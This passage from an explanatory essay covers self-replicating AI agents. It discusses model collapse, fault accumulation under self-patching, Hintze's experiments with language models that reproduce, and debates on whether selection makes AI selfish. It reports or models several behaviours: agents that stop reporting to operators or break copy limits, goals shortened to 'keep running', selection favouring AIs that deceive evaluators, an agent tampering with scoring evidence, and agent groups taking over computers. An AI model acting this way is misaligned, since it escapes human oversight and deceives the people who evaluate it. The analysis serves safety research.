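If the next generation learns only from these, it adds another error of the same size. After *n* generations, the average squared error is *nv*, or 100*v* after 100 generations.

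If each generation instead learns from the real measurements plus all the artificial ones so far, the new batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data in generation *n* and adds only *v/n²* to the squared error. The total is

*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n²*),

which never exceeds 1.64*v*, however many generations follow.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the same kind of limit for a model that fits a line to data. They also trained generations of small language models and image generators, which tended to get worse when synthetic data replaced the original data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original. Shumailov's team had already found only a minor decline when they kept 10% of the original text.

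Zhang, Yuan and Zhang nevertheless count model collapse among the main obstacles to self-improvement. They cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's result, because more data can fail to improve a model without each generation being worse than the last.

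Checking the synthetic data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on generated solutions to a mathematical problem and on generated news summaries. The models collapsed in both cases, but filtering the data with a verifier prevented this, even when the verifier made mistakes.

A verifier protects only the abilities it tests. Absolute-Zero runs a program to check whether the model solved a problem correctly, which keeps wrong answers out of the training. It doesn't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and the model got worse at refusing them.

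### A balance between new faults and repairs

Patching improves an agent only if it removes more faults than it adds. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let *L* be an agent's load, the number of faults it has in some function. Each patch adds *f* faults on average. Tests catch a share *c* of these before the agent adopts the patch, and in each round the agent also fixes a share *g* of the faults it already has. Then

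*next L = L + f(1 − c) − gL.*

The load settles where the new faults equal the repairs:

*L = f(1 − c) / g.*

Suppose that one patch in five adds a fault (*f* = 0.2), tests catch 80% of new faults and the agent fixes 5% of existing ones per round. The load settles at 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 0.8 faults. If the tests catch only 50% and the agent fixes only 1%, it settles at 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 10 faults. The larger load also takes longer to build up. In the second case, an agent that starts without faults would have 6.3 after 100 rounds and might still seem to be declining slowly and indefinitely.

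So far, *c* and *g* have not depended on how many faults the agent has. If the agent writes its own tests and finds its own bugs, its faults may lower both, as in Orgel's loop. The table starts from the better case, with *c* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.05, and each fault reduces both by a fixed percentage.

| Rounds | No reduction | 10% per fault | 20% per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 faults | 0.6 | 0.7 |
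| 100 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Long run | 0.8 | 1.5 | No limit |

With a reduction of 10% per fault, the load settles at about 1.5. But if a single bad patch pushed the load above about 13.6, the agent would add faults faster than it could fix them and wouldn't recover. With a reduction of more than about 14% per fault, the load never settles.

If each fault still makes the agent 20% worse at fixing bugs but someone else runs the tests, *c* stays at 80% and the load settles at one fault instead of growing without limit. The load stops growing because the agent can't corrupt the tests, even though it is no better at writing or repairing code.

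The experiments fit this pattern reasonably well. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved with a benchmark that its agents couldn't edit, and it made false progress when an agent could tamper with the evidence used for scoring. The document editors had no check at all, and their work got worse. SlopCodeBench had reliable tests, but it used them only to measure the agents' performance, never to send back a bad patch. These experiments differ in many other ways, so a direct comparison would have to give identical agents the same tasks and vary only who controls the tests.

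A reliable check also has to cover the right functions. If nobody tests or repairs a function, its *c* and *g* are both zero. At the same rate of new faults, an agent would have 20 faults in that function after 100 rounds, even if the load in its coding ability had settled at 0.8.

### Whether better models would tip the balance

Models have become much better at editing, so patching could eventually remove more faults than it adds. GPT 4o lost 54% of a document's content in the first round trip, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, lost 6%. If *f* fell by the same factor, the load of ten faults in the worse case above would shrink to about one. A better model would probably also write better tests and find more old bugs, which would reduce the load further.

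Patching could then remove faults that the first agent already had, which exact copying can't do. An agent that starts with ten faults and has the better set of values (*f* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.05) would have about 1.5 after 50 rounds.

Progress has been less consistent for code that agents extend themselves. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7. An erosion of 1 would mean that all of a program's complexity is in functions with many branches. Companies have released stronger models since both benchmarks appeared, so these results may understate what agents can do.

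It is less clear that better models will protect untested functions. Shao and colleagues gave seven models misleading memories. GPT-5 was the least likely to act on them, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the strongest models at the time, was the most likely. A more capable agent may also find more ways to satisfy a test without solving the problem, so *c* could fall even as its patches improve.

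## Experiments with language models that reproduce

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents, but their language model never changes. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a preprint from November 2026, Hintze had language models themselves reproduce and tracked what their descendants kept, lost or improved. This experiment seems to be the most direct test so far of whether the biological models apply to language models.

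Researchers have bred simpler self-copying programs since the early 1990s. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer that Thomas Ray started with a single 80-instruction program. The program copied itself into free memory while the simulator flipped random bits. Some descendants lost their copying routine and ran a neighbor's instead. Others shrank to as few as 22 instructions and needed about a sixth of the original computation to copy themselves. When mutations hit at least half the programs in each generation, genomes "melted" and populations often died out. The programs shrank fastest at the next lower rate, when mutations hit one program in four, which fits Eigen's view that evolution goes fastest when copying is just accurate enough.

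Avida, the system used to test survival of the flattest, grew out of Tierra. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (1994) describes how random mutations alter a program before or during copying. The researcher sets the mutation rate, and *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), which Hintze co-wrote, notes that a rate of zero would in principle allow perfect copies. In the experiments with language models, the errors come from the models or from code they write.

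### What a language model can pass on

Hintze distinguishes five ways for a language model to reproduce.

| Method | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Text genome | A program that trains the offspring | Mistakes in writing out the program | Training a small model |
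| Weights as genome | The weights | Random changes by a program the parent writes | Copying a file |
| Teaching | A training program and part of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing out the program | Days on one GPU |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the text | One short training run |

He tested the middle three. Other researchers had already shown the first.

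### A genome made of text

The first genome is a program of 1,791 bytes, and the model that carries it has about 1.2 million weights. Given a fixed opening phrase, the model writes the genome one character at a time. This text then runs as a program in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. The program builds a new model with random weights and trains it to write the same text. As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome serves both as instructions and as something to copy.

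An offspring inherits only the text. Damage to the parent's weights therefore matters to later generations only if it changes what the parent writes.

Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and had each model write 20 offspring genomes. The three models produced 14, 15 and 14 exact copies, which works out at about one wrong character in 5,400. None of the 17 faulty genomes worked. One saved the new model under a misspelled name, so the sandbox couldn't find it.

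In Eigen's terms, *Q* is about 0.72. But if every error is lethal, there is no error threshold, and the lineage only needs an average of 1.4 offspring per parent to maintain its numbers. Seventeen failures are not quite enough to show that every error is lethal. If one in ten errors were harmless, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing no survivors.

To test whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added comments, text that the computer skips when it runs a program. One model miswrote a word in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

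Ray expected mutations to break ordinary code easily, so he gave Tierra a language with only 32 instructions. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, found another way around the problem. Each of their networks learns to copy a string of 100 bits, and a separate network translates the bits into program code. They trained this translator so that a small change in the bits usually has little or no effect on the code. A smaller share of mutations was lethal than is estimated for viruses and yeast. A population of 1,000 networks evolved for 6,000 generations, and its mutation rate evolved too.

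Writing a working text genome takes a capable model. Hintze tried 34 models, and seven of them wrote genomes that lasted at least two generations. Five of the seven were leading commercial models, and the other two were open models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 models he ran on local hardware succeeded.

### Selection for better copying

The first genome leaves selection little to improve, because it already copies well and changes to its code are usually fatal. Hintze therefore built a poor replicator that made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Its genome had 48 extra lines that set the model's size, learning rate and other training options, and a mutation in these lines couldn't break the program.

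A population of 100 such models then competed for computation. Each model received the same amount per generation and used some of it for training and the rest to produce offspring. The sandbox drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. There was no other measure of fitness, so a model could leave more descendants only by copying itself more accurately or training with less computation.

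The population began close to extinction. The original model could produce 24 offspring, and at an exact-copying rate of 5.5%, an average of 1.3 would be exact copies, barely enough to replace it. In the first three generations after the start, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, the exact-copying rate had risen to 92%.

Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two of the extra lines. The first made the model slightly larger, and the second raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

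This matches the biological theory that selection favors accurate copying when most mutations are harmful. The early gains were far too large for drift to outweigh selection, since the first mutation raised exact copies from 2 in 24 to 12 in 21. At 92%, a further gain of one percentage point would give an advantage of only about 1%, roughly the smallest that selection can act on in a population of 100. The run was too short to show whether accuracy would level off there, as Lynch's drift barrier predicts. There was also only one run, and 39 models lost their offspring to a memory failure at the start.

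In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents only by how little computation they needed. In generation 17, a mutant that had barely trained was the parent in 99 of 100 draws. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

None of the biological models predicts such a takeover, because a sterile type normally leaves no descendants. It happened here because the rule for choosing parents ignored whether their offspring worked. This is closer to the earlier example of an operator who copies the best of 5,000 agents, as ranked by a test that omits an important function.

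### What single lineages kept and lost

Following a population for hundreds of generations would have been too expensive, so Hintze next used single lineages. At each step a few offspring competed, and the best one replaced the parent, even if the parent was better. He ran three lineages, each with different content to pass on.

| Content | What selection favored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story that nothing reads | Accurate and cheap copying | After 300 steps, misspelled words and 40% shorter |
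| 100 facts that the model can state | Accurate and cheap copying | After 300 steps, 26 fact lines changed |
| A controller for a simple game | Score in the game | Perfect score at step 107 |

In the game, the player has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. It has a blind spot between its sensors, so it needs to remember what it saw a moment earlier. The original controller handled 47.5% of the blocks correctly, about as many as a random one. After eight steps, the lineage passed 77.5%, the most any controller can reach without memory.

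This fast progress depended on concentrating mutations in the controller. When the genome trained an offspring, it randomly replaced about one in 16 of the letters that specify the controller, so the offspring learned to write the controller with frequent variations and everything else accurately. On average, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent outside the controller. Some disease-causing bacteria similarly have a few genes that mutate much faster than the rest. A program that mutated the same controller without a language model improved it about as fast, so the language model didn't make the search itself any better.

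A wrong fact doesn't affect how many copies a model leaves, so *σ* is 1 for the facts, and they behaved as Eigen's condition predicts for that value. If the fact lines kept changing at the same rate, half would have changed after about 690 steps. The lineage still answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly, so at least ten of the changed lines didn't cause a wrong answer.

The story is a less clear example of drift. Most of its shortening came from two deletions, which selection may have favored because a shorter genome takes less work to copy. The gene losses in *Buchnera* are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The computation per copy also fell more than 20,000-fold in this lineage. During that decline, the lineage lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones, because a model can reproduce a fixed text without it. *Self-Replicating Neural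 Programs* (2021) also reports that training time fell under natural selection.

In the controller lineage, parts of the replicator drifted because only the game score counted. A mutation at step 2 doubled the computation needed to make a copy in two of three models tested. At step 97, another mutation damaged the code that varies the controller, leaving that code unable to write three of its twelve letters. Orgel's repair feedback could start with damage like this, but Hintze reports the lineage for only ten more steps, too few to show whether it caused further damage.

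### Weights as the genome

In the next experiment, the offspring inherited the weights instead of the text. The parent wrote a short program that copied its weights, changed a few at random and saved the result. The offspring didn't inherit this program, so it had to write its own using its altered weights.

The text each model writes also contains a controller for the same game. Each additional block handled correctly raised a model's fitness by 20%. Each model had 10,761 weights, and Hintze tested four mutation rates, from about one changed weight per copy down to about one per 30 copies. At each rate, he ran 100 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations.

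The working models improved from 50% accuracy to only 57–60% on average. Meanwhile, the share of models that could reproduce fell, and it fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Code for copying makes up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that a model writes, so most mutations that change the text damage the copying code.

Hintze calls this mutational meltdown, the downward spiral that Lynch and his colleagues described for small asexual populations. The fit is close, but the populations shrink in different ways. In Lynch's model, the number of individuals falls. Hintze's populations always had 100 places, and the few language models that still worked refilled all of them, but the number of possible parents shrank. If each language model has a 5% chance of working, the chance that all 100 fail in the same generation is 0.6%. If that 5% drops to 2%, the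 chance that all fail rises to 13%, so extinction soon follows.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, models began writing two characters that commented out the mutation instruction, so their weights passed from parent to child unchanged.

This trait spread because it let more children work. If mutation would otherwise prevent one child in six from working, stopping it raises fitness by 20%, as much as handling one more block correctly. Unlike in organisms, perfect accuracy required no extra resources here. These populations no longer accumulated faults, but they also couldn't improve their controllers.

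Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by giving every exact copy a fitness of zero. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

Other designs suggest that these outcomes are not inevitable. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that generate changes to copies of themselves and pass on their own mutation rate. The system always adds a little noise, so some variation remains even if the rate falls to zero, and the rate can rise again. When the researchers reversed the controls in a balancing task, the populations recovered within a few generations.

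Pedersen and colleagues also describe how researchers dealt with copying errors in an earlier system. *Neural Network Quine* (2018) introduced a network that outputs its own weights, but the copies were imperfect, and the descendants could no longer do their other task after some generations. In 2021, Randazzo and colleagues trained networks so that a slightly altered parent still produces a child close to the original. The parent also passes some of its weights to the child unchanged. Like von Neumann's restoring organ, this method corrects small errors before they add up.

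*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) limits the damage more simply, by capping how far a mutation can move any one weight. In that system, an outside rule does the copying.

All these mutations are random, whereas an agent would probably choose which weights to change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without any training. It could try out an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. Eight reported sessions led to three submitted edits, the best of which raised the model's score on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session began with the original weights, so the test doesn't show whether gains or hidden damage would accumulate over generations.

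### Teaching an offspring

The text genome carries very little knowledge, so Hintze also tested whether a real language model could reproduce by teaching. He used Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The model was too small to write a suitable genome itself, so he first trained it to reproduce one.

The genome builds a child model with random weights and runs the parent to generate text for training it. For each word or piece of a word, the child also learns which alternatives the parent gave a high probability. The child occasionally trains on the genome too.

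The child learned the genome well. After a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked and many were exact copies. But it learned much less of everything else. After two billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on seven benchmarks. On a four-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, a child would score about 35% if its parent scored 55%.

The child kept more of the facts that its parent had been surest of, and it agreed with its parent most on text that resembled the parent's own writing. This pattern matches the loss of rare content in model collapse. The training data included no original text to counteract the loss.

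More training would help, but how much is unclear from Hintze's data. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits the data as well. He expects each further generation to lose more. If every child recovered 41% of its parent's margin, only 7% would remain after three generations. Such a lineage might still copy its genome almost perfectly while losing nearly everything else it could do.

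Hintze measured only the first generation. One child trained a grandchild, which shows that the inherited program worked, but not how much the grandchild learned.

Training a child model on two billion tokens takes about two days on a rented data-centre GPU and costs $100 to $200. On a consumer graphics card, it takes three days. Training on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 such models on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. Most researchers therefore cannot currently observe selection in models that reproduce this way.

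### Limits of the experiments

The models in the evolution experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, and their main task was to write out one text. A mutation was therefore likely to damage something they needed to reproduce. The bit-flip experiments showed that large models tolerate many small changes to their weights, so the results of the evolution experiments may overstate how quickly a lineage of large models would melt down.

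The sandbox also shaped the results. It ran the training, set how random the models' writing was, and set the rules of competition. In the text-genome experiments, it also prevented offspring from copying their parent's weight file, which would have been the easiest way for a real agent to reproduce.

The evidence is uneven. The meltdown result comes from 400 populations, plus 80 in the follow-up. The rise to 92% exact copying comes from only one population, and each drift result comes from only one lineage.

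Claude Opus 5.5, an AI assistant, wrote the original genomes and the experiment code, ran every experiment, and helped analyze the data and edit the text. Hintze prompted it, reviewed its code and checked the results. The preprint is marked as a submission to the journal *Artificial Life*, and Hintze promises to release the code once a journal accepts the paper. As of December 2026, there seems to be no peer-reviewed version, published reply or independent replication.

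### Copying the weights and then training them

Hintze didn't test the method closest to what a real agent might do. An agent would probably copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on notes or logs from its work. The copy would start with all of its parent's abilities, so it would avoid the heavy losses that teaching causes. Variation would come from the training text, which the lineage could also pass on and change.

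Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Parts of the method already exist. Models have written their own training data and learned from it, and researchers have bred populations of models by merging their weights. As far as Hintze knows, nobody has let a lineage of models inherit and change its training text while selection acts on the results.

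There is some evidence that inherited text can help even without further training. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in Anthropic's tests, instances of a small Qwen model that read their predecessors' notes raised their success rate from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

An experiment on copying and fine-tuning could borrow the design of Hintze's single lineages. In each generation, several copies would train on slightly different versions of the inherited text, and the copy with the best score on one task would become the next parent. Researchers would also measure abilities that don't affect which copy is chosen, such as answering factual questions or refusing harmful requests. Running the same lineage without selection would show how much of any decline comes from fine-tuning and how much from choosing parents by a single score.

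## Which faults selection removes

In one of Hintze's single lineages, the game controller reached a perfect score, while in another the stored facts changed line by line. Each lineage kept only what affected the choice of the next parent. Within a single agent, the copying routine might likewise stay sound for thousands of generations while other functions decay.

### What selection needs

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies these conditions to AI. A population of agents can meet them because they don't require genes or cells.

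Without inherited differences, selection has nothing to work on, as Hintze found in the populations that stopped mutating.

Selection can remove a fault only if agents start more copies than can last. If every agent, faulty or not, leaves exactly one successor, the proportions never change. If there is room for every copy, faulty agents become a smaller share of the population but don't disappear.

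For selection to remove a fault, the fault also has to take effect soon enough. Suppose agents start one copy a day and run for a month, so their number roughly doubles every day. A fault that crashes an agent right after its second copy cuts this growth to 62% a day. If the crash comes after the tenth copy, the agent makes only a third as many copies as it otherwise would, but the number of agents with the fault still grows by 99.9% a day, because the early copies have already made copies of their own. In a population of a few hundred, chance would matter more than such a small difference. Once the population stops growing, late copies count as much as early ones, and the same fault becomes a serious disadvantage.

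Selection also acts on whole agents. If a patch that speeds up copying by 10% arises in an agent with a fault that slows copying by 3%, the two spread together. Only merging with another agent, or undoing the fault on its own, could separate them.

### How many successors an agent must leave

If successors gain an average of 0.5 harmful faults each, about 61% (*e*⁻⁰·⁵) have no new ones. Each agent must therefore leave more than about 1.65 successors (1/0.607) to avoid extinction, by the condition given earlier. Only faults that hinder survival or copying count as harmful here.

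Whether a lineage of agents survives can depend on whether the parent patches itself too. The earlier agent adds 0.4 copies per interval and has an 80% chance of still running at the end. If only the copies pick up faults, the number of sound agents changes by a factor of 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.61 = 1.04 per interval, so it grows slowly. If the parent picks up faults at the same rate, the factor is (0.8 + 0.4) × 0.61 = 0.73, and sound agents soon disappear. Trying out patches only on copies could therefore protect the lineage.

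The whole population, sound and faulty agents together, grows whenever additions exceed losses. In the simple version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, whether it grows doesn't depend on how many agents there are. Their main result is about agents that collaborate, whose growth does depend on their number.

### Agents that depend on one another

In the collaborative version, all *N* agents make one joint attempt per interval to gain access to more computers. If it succeeds, each of them adds the same average number of agents. Larger groups succeed more often, because they can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find:

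*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)*⁻ᵝ.

Here *p₀* is the success rate of a group of *N₀* agents, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, *β* is 0.035, and the population needs a success rate of 20% to make up for its losses. A group of 16 therefore shrinks. The success rate rises to about 12% with 32 agents and reaches 20% with about 463, and any larger population grows.

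Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. Crawley and Tanaka chose their numbers for illustration and don't claim that any existing population of agents is near such a threshold. They also assume that the agents never run out of computers to take over.

Their model leaves out inherited faults. If faults lowered the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 9%, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 635. A growing population of 500 would then start to shrink, which would lower its success rate further. This resembles mutational meltdown, except that the smaller population does worse even if it accumulates no more faults.

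Collaboration can also shield faults from selection. When a joint attempt succeeds, an agent that contributed nothing still adds as many agents to the population as its partners do. It is like a molecule that benefits from its partners' help without giving any. Selection could remove such agents if the population were divided into separate groups, because groups with many idle members would succeed less often.

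### The two terms of the Price equation

The version of the Price equation given earlier leaves out changes between parent and offspring. Harris starts from the full equation:

*change in average = covariance with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring.*

The first part is the selection term, and the second is the mutation term, which gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

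In the earlier example, agents that retry failed transfers leave three copies for every two left by the others, and selection raises their share from 50% to 60%. Suppose that bad patches remove the retry routine from 20% of the retrying agents' copies. The mutation term is then 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12, which more than cancels the gain of 0.1 from selection, so the share falls to 48%. It eventually settles at 40%.

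The characteristic can also be fitness itself. If offspring never differ from their parents, the mutation term is zero, and average fitness rises by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. Here the rise is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, from 2.5 copies to 2.6. This is a form of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Because a variance is never negative, average fitness can't fall.

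The theorem no longer guarantees this once mutation matters. When an AI redesigns its successor, the mutation term could be large in either direction.

### Descent as a tree of designs

Harris describes redesign by considering all the programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory. The number of such programs has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or do nothing, but a tiny fraction might be AIs that can design successors. In his tree of designs, each AI has a fixed probability of producing each possible successor.

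People don't control those probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each AI's successors get. In the model, that amount is the AI's fitness.

Nothing in this set-up makes successors better than their parents. In the simplest tree, every AI designs one slightly less fit successor, and this continues forever. Average fitness can fall to zero because there are no alternatives for selection to favour. Harris finds it counterintuitive that a capable AI would design a worse one, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness may sometimes be necessary for later success. Two such losses led to the best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

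An AI's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to the future of its lineage. Harris uses a *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. He averages the fitness of all an AI's descendants in each generation, then takes the geometric mean of these averages over generations. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, the square root of 1 × 4. It would eventually outgrow a lineage that stays at 1.9, although it grows more slowly in every other generation.

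A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. If a branch has a lower exponent than the whole population, its share shrinks towards zero, however well it does at first. So selection can remove an AI that works well but designs bad successors, though this may take many generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also evaluates an agent by its descendants.

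### What a locked copy guarantees

Harris then asks what would stop average fitness from falling. Suppose first that every AI has at least a probability *η* of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth is then at least *η* times the highest fitness the lineage can reach. If *η* is 10% and the highest fitness is 2, that minimum is only 0.2. Average fitness can also keep going up and down.

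The stronger condition is that every AI has a probability of at least *η* of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and makes only locked copies. The difference shows when, for example, the first AI leaves two successors and every redesign lowers that number by 10%.

| Generation | Average fitness if every successor is a redesign | Average fitness if one successor in ten is a locked copy |
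|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.85 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

With locked copies, average fitness falls at first because most successors are worse. But locked copies of the first AI keep doubling every generation while the redesigned lines slow down, so the locked copies take over. If one of the redesigns had left three successors, its locked copies would have taken over instead.

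Harris proves that average fitness always converges on the highest reachable value under this condition, if fitness has an upper limit. This happens because at least a share *η* of an unlocked AI's successors go to a locked line, so the remaining unlocked AIs can't keep growing in number as fast as locked copies of the best designs.

Without the upper limit, a new design might be so fit that it outnumbers all earlier locked copies in a single generation. If most of its other successors are useless, useless AIs make up most of the population for a while, and this can happen repeatedly.

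The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes. The model also allows arbitrarily small fractions of a population, so a design with a one in a billion chance of appearing always appears. In a population of a thousand agents, that design might never appear, and drift could remove a locked line while it is still rare.

By the end, almost the whole population is locked copies, which can't improve. This does no harm in the model, where each design's fitness stays fixed, but in a changing environment the locked copies would build up a lag load.

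Harris also leaves out communication and competition between AIs, changes in an AI's design strategy in response to others, and the merging of code from different lineages. The mathematics depends less on his assumption that people control computing power. If agents obtained their own computers, as in the tests by Air and colleagues, the theorem could still apply, but fitness would measure how well agents obtain computers. The population would converge on the designs that spread best, which might be quite different from those people would choose.

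### Functions that copying does not need

The effect of selection on a fault depends on how the affected function contributes to copying. The table covers the case where nobody tests the agents or decides which of them may copy themselves.

| Function that fails | Effect on copying | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring files to a new computer | Copying fails | Selection removes the fault |
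| Earning money | Fewer copies, if agents pay for their computers | Selection removes the fault |
| Answering questions about history | None | The function decays |
| Reporting to an operator | Slightly more copies, because reporting takes time | The fault spreads slowly |
| Limiting the number of copies | Many more copies | The fault spreads fast |

For the third row, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, so only the mutation term remains. If 5% of copies lose the ability in each generation, about 60% of agents still have it after ten generations and 0.6% after a hundred.

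Suppose reporting reduces the number of copies an agent makes by 5%. If 1% of agents have stopped reporting, they will make up half of the population after about 90 generations, even if no further agents lose the function. A broken limit on copying spreads much faster. If normal agents make two copies each and one agent in a thousand makes ten, the descendants of the faulty agents will make up three quarters of the population after five generations. At the pace of the longest chain that Air and colleagues recorded, five generations would take less than five hours.

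An agent's original goal may also be unnecessary for copying. Suppose an agent is told to keep a hospital's website running, and a summary in its notes shortens this to "keep running". Copies with the shorter version can multiply just as well, and they save the work of maintaining the website. The goal would be safer if the hospital paid for the agent's computers and stopped paying when the website failed.

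An operator can protect other functions in the same way, by making copying depend on them. If agents that stop reporting have a 10% chance per generation of being shut down before they copy, they lose more than the 5% they save by not reporting, and selection preserves reporting. However, selection preserves whatever the operator accepts as a report, so an agent that sends the same reassuring message every day would avoid being shut down without doing the work of reporting.

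### Selection for deception

Harris models this problem by treating fitness as the sum of two inherited parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. The two vary independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors.

If the conditions for convergence hold, total fitness approaches its maximum. Total fitness is the sum of two independent parts, capability and deception, and is highest only when both are, so the population ends up as capable and as deceptive as it can get. Capability doesn't displace deception, because an AI with both always leaves more successors than an AI with only one.

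Selection favors deception only if deceptive AIs leave more successors on average than honest ones. Suppose undetected deception gives an AI 10% more successors, but an AI caught deceiving gets none. Selection then favors deception only if evaluators detect it less than about 9% of the time. Even if evaluators are strict, the kinds of deception they are worst at detecting could survive.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a computing task, instead of human judgement. This could remove the advantage of deceiving people, but he acknowledges that AIs could still find ways to score well without doing the task properly. One agent did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's automatic scoring.

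High fitness doesn't guarantee safety, even without deception. Harris shows that if usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and has upper and lower limits, average usefulness converges along with fitness. But if a single bad AI could cause a catastrophe, making such AIs ever rarer might not be enough.

### Breeding or evolution in the wild

Researchers disagree about whether selection will make AI selfish. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it probably will. According to Boudry and Friederich, he reasons that AI systems in a competitive economy meet Lewontin's conditions, and that natural selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival and resources first. Organisms evolve altruism only in special circumstances, such as when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will apply to AI systems far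 more capable than people.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition that includes breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

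Boudry and Friederich think the key factor is who controls reproduction. They argue that AI is still domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They also point out that developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from one another, while organisms mostly evolve through small changes within separate lines of descent. None of this makes AI safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and could breed AI systems for war. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human control would be a grave danger.

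An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation is circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide them. Harris's model suggests a way around this objection, since it requires no motive, only an inherited difference that leads evaluators to rate some AIs too highly. Even so, as Boudry and Friederich also argue, selection could build up such traits gradually only if developers missed them or failed to respond over many generations.

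In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in a paper on "evolvable AI", AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people control selection and reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody controls them. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model like genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control.

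According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, developers will probably select AI for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks, which may weaken their control over it. A dog breeder who selected only for intelligence might likewise end up with dogs that are hard to manage.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that the evolutionary methods now used in AI development are still a form of breeding, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise argues that uncontrolled evolution is further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three respond that current systems have already copied themselves in tests, and that society shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm is so great. They concede that this ability did not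 evolve.

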